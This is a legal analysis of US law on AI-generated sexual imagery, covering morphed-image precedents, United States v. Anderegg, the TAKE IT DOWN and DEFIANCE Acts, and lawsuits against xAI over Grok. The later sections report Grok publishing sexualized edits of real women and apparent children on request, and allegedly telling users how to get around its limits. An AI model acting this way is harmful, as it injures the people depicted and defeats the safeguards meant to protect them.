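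The Eighth Circuit reasoned differently in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). The defendant had put the face of his underage half-sister on an adult's body and sent her the image. The judges doubted that it belonged in *Ferber*'s category of unprotected speech, because making it had not involved the sexual abuse of a minor. *Stevens* had discouraged courts from adding to such categories, so the court applied strict scrutiny. It still upheld the conviction, because it found a compelling interest in protecting children from the psychological harm of such images and no less restrictive way to protect them.

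In *State v. Zidel* (2008), New Hampshire's highest court reversed convictions for possessing images that combined girls' faces with adult bodies. The court reasoned that keeping the pictures did not harm the girls if no child had taken part in a sexual act and the defendant had not distributed them. The federal courts that treat morphed images as unprotected do not accept this distinction between possession and distribution. It is also difficult to apply, since someone who makes a digital image can send it to a whole school in seconds.

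The same law applies when software generates the whole picture, provided the child is recognizable. However, ordinary nudity does not meet the federal definition of sexually explicit conduct, so the law may not cover some nudified pictures of pupils. For laws on fake images of adults, *Anderson* is probably the most useful of these rulings, because the court upheld the conviction without relying on a category of unprotected speech. A state could argue that an adult's face deserves similar protection, although much of the court's reasoning rested on the special vulnerability of children.

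### United States v. Anderegg

Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, used the AI image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to produce hundreds of realistic sexual images of children. In October 2023, Instagram's parent company reported a user who had sent apparently AI-generated images to a minor, and investigators traced the account to Anderegg, according to Lee (2026) in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. The government concedes that the charged images do not depict an actual child and that it cannot link them to one.

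Because no child was identifiable, prosecutors relied on the obscenity offense from the PROTECT Act. They charged Anderegg with producing, distributing, and possessing the images, and with transferring them to a minor under 16. Newser's *Appeal Asks* reports that he claimed a right under *Stanley* to make and possess obscene material at home. In February 2025, Judge James Peterson of the Western District of Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge but kept the other three. The government appealed.

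On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal. According to the full opinion, in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's computer and software had passed through interstate commerce. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too, and that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. The court disagreed, because *Stanley* had depended on the privacy of the home rather than on what the films showed.

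The government then had to show that virtual images should be treated like the real ones in *Osborne*. It returned to the four justifications that the Supreme Court had rejected in *Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. That decision had left room for a ban if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but Lee found that the government had mostly repeated its old brief. Lee also looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. A 2021 US Sentencing Commission study found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offense, but this doesn't show that the images caused the conduct. The commission's 2012 report said that most research had not found that viewing causes sex offenses in people without other risk factors.

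The ruling protects a person who keeps at home an obscene image that depicts no real child, and only against a possession charge. Anderegg still faces charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor, and under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning a person who downloads such an image can be guilty of receiving it. If Peterson correctly kept the production charge, a person may have a right to keep an image on a laptop but not to make it there. The Seventh Circuit did not resolve this, because only the government had appealed and its appeal concerned only the possession charge.

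The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It does not directly conflict with a 2019 Eighth Circuit ruling that upheld the same possession provision, because that case was a facial challenge and Anderegg's was as-applied. But state bans on possession are now more open to challenge. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) reports that the decision could lead to a test of Texas's law. Texas courts must follow the Supreme Court decisions on which the Seventh Circuit relied, though not the Seventh Circuit's own ruling.

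Judge Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, wrote a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance. Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also want the Court to provide it. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated images on this scale and that its reasoning should be reexamined. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, calls on the Court to clarify both obscenity and child pornography law. There was no public report of a petition to the Supreme Court in Anderegg's case by early December 2026.

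### Do real children's photographs in the training data matter?

An image generator learns from existing pictures, so photographs of real children may have helped produce an image that depicts no real child. The child-protection group PACT makes this argument in *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* and urges the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision. In Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, one speaker explains that publicly available models had trained on both explicit material and pictures of children, and that the two sometimes overlapped. Lee's concurrence cites research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. Lee suggested that the concerns in *Osborne* about the market may return if generated images create a demand for real ones to train on.

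This argument is strongest when developers train a model on records of abuse. A victim can reasonably object to a company copying those records, just as the Supreme Court recognized in *Ferber* that circulating them causes harm. But most pictures of children are family or school photographs taken without abuse. The law on morphed images may already cover a generated image that resembles one of those children, but if the image resembles none of them, it is hard to say which child it harms.

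When training data includes abuse images, most of the wrong lies in collecting and copying them, which the government can already punish. Someone who later uses the model may not know what it was trained on. A developer could also remove every abuse image and still have a model that combines what it learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. A ban on all virtual images would therefore go well beyond the harm this argument identifies. A narrower law against knowingly distributing models trained on abuse images would fit *Ferber* better, as would prosecuting someone who deliberately added such images to a model. In Anderegg's case, Lee thought the record contained too little evidence to assess any effect on demand.

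### When nobody can tell the difference

The government has a better argument when a generated image looks exactly like a photograph. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), the Tenth Circuit held that prosecutors did not always need an expert to prove that a picture showed a real child, because jurors could still tell real images from virtual ones. That assumption is much less safe now. The government told the Seventh Circuit that investigators would waste time looking for children who don't exist. Lee, concurring, notes that abusers may also disguise real photographs as computer-generated. Courts must distinguish between kinds of images, but Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, expects online platforms to report real and generated ones alike, which adds to the burden on investigators.

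Kennedy's answer in 2002 did not depend on how realistic the fakes were. If speech could be banned for resembling unlawful speech, the government could ban more as technology improved, without showing that the new material hurt anyone. More realistic fakes also strengthen the Court's point about the market, because they give a producer less reason to abuse a child. Some producers may do so anyway, and cheap fakes may attract new viewers who later seek out real images. The evidence before the Seventh Circuit did not settle whether either happens.

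If prosecutors cannot tell whether a picture is real, they can also charge its production, distribution or receipt under the obscenity offense, which doesn't require a real child. That leaves a gap for private possession, because someone holding a real photograph might claim that software made it. The 2003 revised definition would make that person prove that claim. Someone who generated an image might have the original files and prompts, but someone who downloaded it might be unable to show where it came from.

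If the government asked the Supreme Court to close this gap, it would need to answer the question Thomas raised in 2002 by identifying people who possessed images of real abuse but escaped conviction because prosecutors could not prove the images were real. *Anderegg* is not such a case, because the government agreed from the start that the defendant's images showed no actual child.

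## The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Child pornography law doesn't protect adults from nudification software, and it may not fully protect pupils either. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) recounts how, in October 2023, classmates of two high school students used such software on photographs from the students' social media profiles. The families asked Congress for a federal law, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a bill. According to Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Senator Cory Booker briefly delayed it because he thought some of its language was vague and its criminal penalties might be overbroad, but he gave way to public pressure. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April.

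The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) contains two separate laws. One makes it a federal crime to publish NCII, real or fake, and took effect when President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025. The other requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Platforms had a year to prepare before this duty began on May 19, 2026. The crime has many limits that the removal duty lacks, so a court could easily uphold the crime but not the removal duty.

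### What prosecutors must prove

The Act calls a fabricated image a "digital forgery." This is an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person, made with software or other technology, including by altering a real photograph. A reasonable person viewing it as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual." Cartoons and crude composites therefore fall outside the crime. But the definition will cover more images as software improves, even if Congress doesn't amend it.

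Congress took the Act's narrow definition of "intimate" from its 2022 law on suing over intimate images. The picture must show sexual conduct, certain bodily fluids, or uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples. A fake that puts a colleague in a bikini does not qualify, even if it humiliates her. To be identifiable, the person must appear at least in part, along with their face, likeness or another recognizable feature such as a birthmark.

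For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant used an online service to "knowingly publish" it;
- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant meant the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm.

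The Act does not criminalize making or keeping a forgery. The requirement that publication be online is easy to meet because the statutory term covers most internet applications and services, according to the Congressional Research Service. "Publish" is harder to interpret because Congress did not define it. Posting to a public website clearly counts, but a defendant who sent a forgery to one friend in a private message could argue that this is not publishing.

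The Act is also unclear about how much a defendant must know. The word "knowingly" comes just before "publish a digital forgery," but the clause on consent mentions no state of mind. The Supreme Court often extends "knowingly" to the facts that make conduct criminal. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), it required proof that a distributor of child pornography knew the performer was a minor. If courts read the Act the same way, someone who honestly believed that the person depicted in a forgery had agreed to its publication would not be guilty. For real images, the Act explicitly sets a lower standard. Prosecutors need only show that the defendant should have known the subject expected privacy, a negligence test that is open to challenge after *Counterman*.

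Congress defined consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization," free from force, fraud or coercion. The Act, like the state laws on real images, does not treat consent to making or sending an image as consent to publishing it.

The harm may be psychological, financial or reputational, and the prosecutor must prove either that the defendant intended it or that it occurred. A man who posts forgeries only to attract viewers is therefore guilty if someone he depicts suffers such harm. The federal crime is thus broader than Vermont's, which requires intent to harm.

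The Act exempts police work, legal proceedings, medical uses and good-faith reports of unlawful content, as well as people who publish images of themselves. It has no separate exemption for news or parody, so a journalist or satirist would have to rely mainly on the public-concern element.

The elements change when the person shown is under 18.

| | Real image of an adult | Forgery of an adult | Real or forged image of a minor |
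|---|---|---|---|
| Consent or privacy | Defendant knew or should have known that the person expected privacy | Person did not consent to publication | Prosecutors need not prove either |
| Public concern | Image must not depict a matter of public concern | Same | Prosecutors need not address it |
| Harm or purpose | Intended or actual harm | Same | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone sexually |
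| Longest prison term | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Longest term for a threat to publish | 2 years | 18 months | 3 years if real, 30 months if forged |

The purpose requirement for pictures of minors keeps a parent's picture of a toddler in the bath out of the criminal law. The offense also excludes child pornography and obscene depictions of child abuse, which other federal statutes punish far more heavily. That leaves mostly nudified pictures of pupils, but these are often made by other pupils, and federal prosecutors rarely charge minors.

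### Three invented images

Suppose Dale copies a holiday photograph of a coworker, Nina, from her public profile, turns it into a realistic nude and posts it on a forum. The picture is a digital forgery. Nina shared the original herself, but she never exposed what the fake depicts, and her body is not a matter of public concern. Dale has committed the crime if she finds the picture and is distressed. But if she never finds it, and he posted it only to show off the software, prosecutors may struggle to prove that he intended or caused harm.

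Now suppose Dale prints "AI-generated" across the bottom of the picture. His lawyer will argue that a reasonable person who views it "as a whole" reads the label and knows the image is not authentic. The prosecutor will reply that the label describes the picture but doesn't change how Nina looks in it. The words "as a whole" seem to favor Dale, at least when the label is inside the image and hard to miss. A disclaimer in a caption would help him less, because the definition concerns the depiction itself.

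An early court finding favors the prosecutor. In June 2026, federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two domains that carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that a judge had found probable cause to believe the domains were being used to violate the Act. The judge found this even though the name CFAKE indicated that the pictures were fake. But a judge who issues a warrant normally hears only from the government, and probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial.

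Finally, suppose that an artist posts a lifelike picture of a senator giving a budget speech naked, with the title *The Emperor's New Budget*. Nobody would think that the senator had done this, so the artist can argue, as Dale did, that a reasonable person would not take the image as authentic. If the court considers only how realistic the body looks, that argument fails, and the artist must argue instead that the picture shows a matter of public concern. The budget is a matter of public concern, but the statutory test is whether "what is depicted" is one, and a prosecutor could say that the picture depicts a naked man. The harm element gives the artist little help, because satirists usually want to damage a politician's reputation.

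A court would probably side with the artist, if only because convicting someone for political satire would raise a serious First Amendment problem. But that outcome would depend on the court reading the public-concern element generously, and the removal duty has no such element.

### The duty to remove

The duty applies to any website, online service or app that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content." It also applies to services that publish or host NCII in the regular course of business. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a compliance guide from an association of privacy professionals, stresses that the definition extends well beyond social media. Congress excluded email, broadband providers, and sites that mainly publish their own material and merely let readers comment. It did not exclude private messaging, so a company that runs an encrypted chat service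 could receive requests about images it cannot see.

The person shown, or someone authorized to act for that person, must send a written request containing:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide;
- contact details.

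Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies." A cropped or edited copy may not count as identical. The Act doesn't require platforms to scan new uploads, so a victim may have to report the same picture again. Platforms must explain the process in a clear and conspicuous notice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, has asked for more than the statute requires. The National Law Review reports that the FTC urged platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and suggested giving each request a tracking number or something similar.

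The Act protects a platform from any claim over material it removed in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. It sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the material no right to an explanation or an appeal. The federal takedown system for copyright, created by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, has both kinds of safeguard. Someone who knowingly makes a false copyright claim can owe damages, and a user can send a counter-notice, after which the site generally restores the material unless the claimant sues.

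Platforms have a strong incentive to remove whatever people report. The FTC puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. Suppose a moderator thinks a request is 90% likely to be false. If the FTC fined the platform the full amount for every image it wrongly kept, the expected penalty for keeping this one would be about $5,300, and there would be no penalty for removing it. The real figure is much lower because the FTC will surely miss most violations, but few platforms have any reason to accept even a small risk for the sake of one user's post.

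The duty also covers images that are legal to publish. A requester must say that the platform is carrying an intimate depiction of an identifiable person without their consent, but doesn't have to show harm or a lack of public concern. The removal section doesn't mention realism either. The senator's staff could therefore ask a platform to remove the naked budget speech even if a prosecutor could never convict the artist, and the platform would have 48 hours to comply.

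### Do platforms remove the images?

Before the duty took effect, many victims found that platforms ignored them. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 victims about reporting NCII and concluded that the process was "hostile, opaque, and ineffective." The sample is too small to show how common such experiences are, but an experiment on X, also led by Li, is consistent with their findings.

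In the 2024 experiment, Li's team generated 50 nude images of people who do not exist and uploaded them to X. The researchers then posed as the people shown and reported 25 of the images as copyright infringements under the DMCA and 25 as violations of X's policy on nonconsensual nudity. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that X removed all 25 of the copyright images within 25 hours and none of the others during the three-week study.

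Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and ignores its own policies. That seems right for X in 2024, since it is hard to think of another reason for such a complete difference in how X treated two sets of similar images. The study covered only X, so it doesn't show how other platforms behaved. Most deepfake victims could not have relied on copyright instead, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it.

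The Act puts legal pressure behind NCII reports too, so Li's result gives some reason to expect faster removals. The evidence since then is mostly about reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 platforms, which its reporters repeated three times between May 12 and May 19, 2026. They found a way to report a sexual deepfake on every platform except Apple's App Store, though some routes were hard to find and Bluesky's required an account. They did not test whether platforms acted on reports.

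Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Li's experiment since the deadline. A repeat on X would be the most direct test of whether the law works. It would be more informative if the researchers also sent false requests about lawful pictures to see how often X removed them. The platforms already hold much of the relevant data. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on them to include requests under the Act in the transparency reports that many already publish.

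Li also points out that even when a platform acts quickly, victims still have to search for images of their own abuse, document them, report them and start again when the images appear on another site. Indicator adds that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups that the victim cannot enter.

### Enforcement so far

By July 2026, prosecutors had charged at least three people under the Act, according to Beck. One of them, James Strahler of Ohio, became the first person convicted. Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026) reported on April 9 that he had pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries.

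Strahler had harassed at least six women with threats and with real and fake sexual images. He sent some of the fakes to the women's relatives and coworkers and demanded real nude pictures in return for not sending more. Prosecutors said he had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used over 100 web-based models. In September 2026, a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

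Strahler's 15-year sentence is little evidence of how severe the new law is, and prosecutors could have put him in prison without it. The Act's maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years, so nearly all of the 15 years must rest on his other crimes. The ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted* dates his messages from December 2024 to June 2025, so most of them came before the Act became law.

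The other two cases depend much more on the new crime. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, with posting sexual deepfakes to websites. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* attributes at least 360 albums showing about 90 women to Shannon, and about 113 albums showing about 50 women to Hernandez. Viewers had opened Shannon's content millions of times and Hernandez's nearly a million times. The women Shannon allegedly depicted include politicians and entertainers, while some of those Hernandez allegedly depicted are private citizens. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

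These defendants are unusually prolific. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about a former boyfriend or a classmate who makes a few images. That seems reasonable, because the FBI has limited time and a single posting carries a short sentence. State prosecutors might take such cases, but Cole notes that Ohio, where Strahler lived, had no law specifically on deepfakes.

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duty, according to the FTC (2026). On the day of the deadline, the agency opened a website to collect complaints from victims about platforms that fail to act. It then sent warning letters to 12 nudification services, which it said appeared to be violating the Act because they gave victims no way to request removal.

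The letters to the 12 nudification services stretch the removal duty somewhat. The duty concerns images "published on" a platform, but a nudification tool may return a picture only to the customer who ordered it. The victim then doesn't know the picture exists, and the service has nothing on display to remove. The FTC has a stronger case against services that also host galleries of their output. Even if all 12 complied, they could go on making the images. Many such services also operate from abroad.

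In September 2026 the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have published how many it has received, and there was no public report of a lawsuit or penalty against any platform by early December. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of reported cases doesn't show that the agency is ignoring violations. But platforms have yet to see what happens to a company that ignores the 48-hour limit, and they will find out only if the FTC brings a case, because the Act doesn't let victims sue platforms.

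### The First Amendment objections

Most critics of the Act object mainly to the removal duty. Miers, who accepts that NCII is a serious harm, calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship." Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that the deadline, the fines and the protection for platforms that wrongly remove content encourage them to "shoot first, ask questions never." She expects people to send false requests against transgender people, sex workers who publish their own images, and critics of the government. President Trump gave critics an example of possible misuse in a 2025 speech to Congress, when he said of the bill, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Pfefferkorn also fears that the Act will be enforced selectively and that platforms on good terms with the administration will face little risk.

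The sponsors answered that the bill was narrow. When Cruz introduced it in 2024, his office said it complied with the First Amendment partly by requiring that a fake look real to a reasonable person. This is a good answer for the crime but not for the removal duty, which doesn't contain the requirement. *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act*, from the office of the bill's lead House sponsor, instead emphasizes the legal barriers victims faced when they tried to get images removed. Li's experiment supports that point. A slower process would also seriously harm victims, since strangers can copy a picture thousands of times while a moderator considers it.

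The criminal provision would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. It resembles the state laws that five high courts upheld, and its public-concern and harm elements exclude many of the cases that worried the dissenting judges. A defendant's best arguments would be that the Act allows conviction without intent to harm, and that a fake reveals nothing private.

The removal duty is more vulnerable. It is content-based, because it applies only to intimate images, and it requires a private company to delete some speech that the government could not punish. Platforms could also invoke the protection that *Moody* gave their editorial choices. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger could also propose plausible alternatives. Congress could have penalized knowingly false requests, exempted matters of public concern, or given users an appeal after removal, and none of these would delay the removal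 of a genuine victim's image. The government would probably reply that platforms need only "reasonably comply," and that the required signature and supporting information already discourage false requests. But a platform has no reason to examine that information closely, which weakens the reply.

No court appears to have ruled on whether either part of the Act is constitutional. Strahler pleaded guilty, and the judge who authorized the domain seizures decided only whether there was probable cause. A challenge to the removal duty may take longer to reach a court, because the people with the strongest complaints are users whose lawful posts are removed, and they cannot recover damages from a platform that acted in good faith. Suing the government is difficult too. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to sue officials who had pressed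 platforms to remove posts, partly because the users could not show that the officials had caused the removals.

A platform could sue more easily, but several told Indicator that they had supported the bill, and Meta still does. Challenging a law against deepfake pornography would also bring bad publicity. The most likely challenger is a platform that the FTC has already penalized. If it won, the criminal provision would remain in force, because the Act provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives.

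### The DEFIANCE Act

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a victim must wait for a prosecutor or the FTC to act. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand on the bill, explains that victims could sue anyone who knowingly made a fake without consent, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. Nina could therefore sue Dale for making the picture of her even if he never posted it.

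The Senate bill is also clearer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act on two points. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and recklessness is the standard *Counterman* set for threats. Labeling an image as fake also does not exempt it. This would help Nina in a civil suit, but the meaning of "digital forgery" in the criminal law would remain just as uncertain.

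Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead seek their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue and could ask to use a pseudonym, which partly addresses the worry that a lawsuit spreads the victim's name. The bill would help less when the defendant has no money or can't be identified. It would also settle the doubt over whether the 2022 right to sue covers fabricated images.

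Some digital-rights advocates prefer this approach to takedowns. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from a group that opposes online censorship, argues that the bill's specificity protects lawful speech. The bill targets the person who made or spread the fake and gives platforms no new reason to delete posts. A court would also decide whether the image was unlawful before the defendant had to pay.

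The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026. It has House sponsors from both parties, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Laurel Lee of Florida, who held a press conference for it later that month (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates*, 2026). The House had still not voted by early December. Ocasio-Cortez attributes the delay to her name being on the bill (DeFrank, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, 2026). The entertainer Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol in November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

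## Enforcement against Grok and nudify websites

The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act mainly concern people who make or share fakes and sites that display them. Officials and victims have also used older laws against the companies that supply the software. The company behind Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, is rich and easy to find, but it is unclear whether the law holds it responsible for what users ask the chatbot to make. Small nudify websites openly advertise conduct that several laws forbid, but their owners are hard to find.

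### What Grok's users could do

Musk's company xAI develops Grok and has built it into his social network, X. (SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026.) In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy" mode for explicit pictures and videos. At first only paying subscribers could have Grok edit photographs on X, but in December xAI opened image generation to everyone. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, users could tag Grok in a post with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes," and Grok would publish the result in reply. An ordinary nudify tool returns the picture privately, leaving the user to decide whether to post it.

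The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualized images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million Grok had posted, classified them with the help of AI, and scaled up the result. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) gives the total as roughly 3 million in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put it anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

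The New York Times counted 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated, more conservatively, that 41% of them, about 1.8 million, were sexualized. ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* reports that plaintiffs have combined the two estimates into a range of 41% to 65%. Neither total is a count of illegal images. The center included people in swimwear and underwear and did not check whether they had consented. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry put women in bikinis, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of "intimate" does not cover such pictures.

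On January 8, xAI again restricted the feature on X, limiting it to paying users. Virginia's attorney general later said this "simply made that generation profitable." The company then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that it would block some content by location. But Baldocchi notes in *Defective by Design?* that the Associated Press could still make such images from a free account in California.

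### The state attorneys general

California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and ordered xAI to stop. Thirty-five attorneys general, from states, territories and the District of Columbia, sent the company a joint letter the same month. Baltimore sued in March under the city's consumer protection ordinance. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that both used their consumer protection statutes.

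Virginia's main claim is that Musk's companies misled the public about their safeguards. In January X described changes meant to stop Grok from undressing real people, but Virginia says users could still do it through Grok's separate app and website. The state also alleges that xAI published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and stating that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean underage. The company replies that it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

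A consumer protection suit avoids much of the law that makes deepfake statutes vulnerable to challenge. The First Amendment does not protect misleading statements that a company makes to sell a product, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own promises. But such a suit deals with sexual images only indirectly, because the law protects customers from deception, and many of the women in the pictures never used Grok. A company that made no promises about safety would also be harder to sue on these grounds.

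Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, any profits from the violations, and an order to stop. The total penalty will therefore depend heavily on how a court counts violations. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in these and other cases. Virginia would have to prove 200,000 willful violations to win that much in penalties. The two states also allege that Grok can still produce non-consensual sexual images and gives users instructions for getting around its limits (The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026)). Minnesota acted more directly by banning nudification tools, and xAI failed in September to block that law (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)).

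### The victims' suits

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15 over sexual images of her, arguing that Grok is a defective product. The company almost immediately sued her in Texas, where X's terms of service require users to bring their disputes. In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she sought an appeal (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

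A proposed class action in San José has done better. The first plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on January 2. The next day she found that Grok had published a version showing her in a bikini. Three others have joined her, including a man from New Jersey. xAI again asked to move the case to Texas, pointing out that the three plaintiffs who use X had clicked "Got it" on a notice about its terms. In September the judge declined to move or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI's argument about its terms is weaker against the fourth plaintiff, because nobody alleges that she ever used X. She says her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child.

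Three Tennessee teenagers filed a second class action in March, alleging that someone used an app running on xAI's model to make sexual images and videos of them. *Class Action Complaint*, by their lawyers Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues (2026), relies partly on a federal statute that lets victims of child pornography sue those who produce, distribute or possess it. The lawyers argue that xAI did all three, and that it licensed its model to outside companies, often abroad, in an attempt to "outsource the liability."

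By July the Tennessee case had five young plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion. One of the newer plaintiffs, from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images from a photograph of her at age 11. She also alleges that xAI reported him to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children but sent only the original, innocent photograph and did not answer when police asked for the rest.

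In Arkansas, two families sued xAI in late July over fake sexual images of their daughters, who were under 15. In August the same law firm announced its fourth suit against xAI, on behalf of a 16-year-old boy (Potts Law Firm (2026)). As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether xAI is liable in any of these cases.

xAI has sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, xAI alleges that since December he had uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and asked Grok to make them pornographic. The company wants Harwood to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue it, as its terms of service require, but few individuals could afford to do so even if xAI wins.

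The complaint against Harwood also gives the company's own enforcement figures for 2026. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes them as 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the clearinghouse and at least 244 arrests. The arrests far outnumber the known prosecutions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act and suggest that police can find individual offenders when a company keeps records and hands them over, at least when the images show children.

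### Is Grok's output "provided by another"?

Section 230 protects a company from liability only for content that someone else provided, so to use this defense, xAI must argue that Grok's pictures come from its users.

xAI's best argument is that the user chooses the victim, supplies the photograph and writes the instruction. In the Harwood case, the company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control." Courts have often protected companies whose neutral tools people misuse. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), for example, the Ninth Circuit protected a dating site after someone used its questionnaire to create a fake profile of an actress.

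Martin and colleagues reply that the user controls nothing after typing the prompt, and that the picture "could not have existed but for the model." The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* points out that neither the user nor the chatbot is clearly the only speaker. This favors the plaintiffs, because under Section 230 a user and xAI can both be responsible for the same picture. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write the law, says it does not protect Grok's output, though a court need not follow a legislator's later opinion.

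Courts usually ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If a user gives Grok a picture of a clothed woman and the instruction "Remove her clothes," Grok draws the nude body that makes the result unlawful. By contrast, the dating site in *Carafano* only supplied a form, and a person filled in the false answers.

The closest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), concerns advertising. Investors who lost money to a stock fraud promoted on Facebook alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false advertisements for the scammers. Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Seeborg wrote that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' ideas, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." The same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*,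 whose plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent advertisements.

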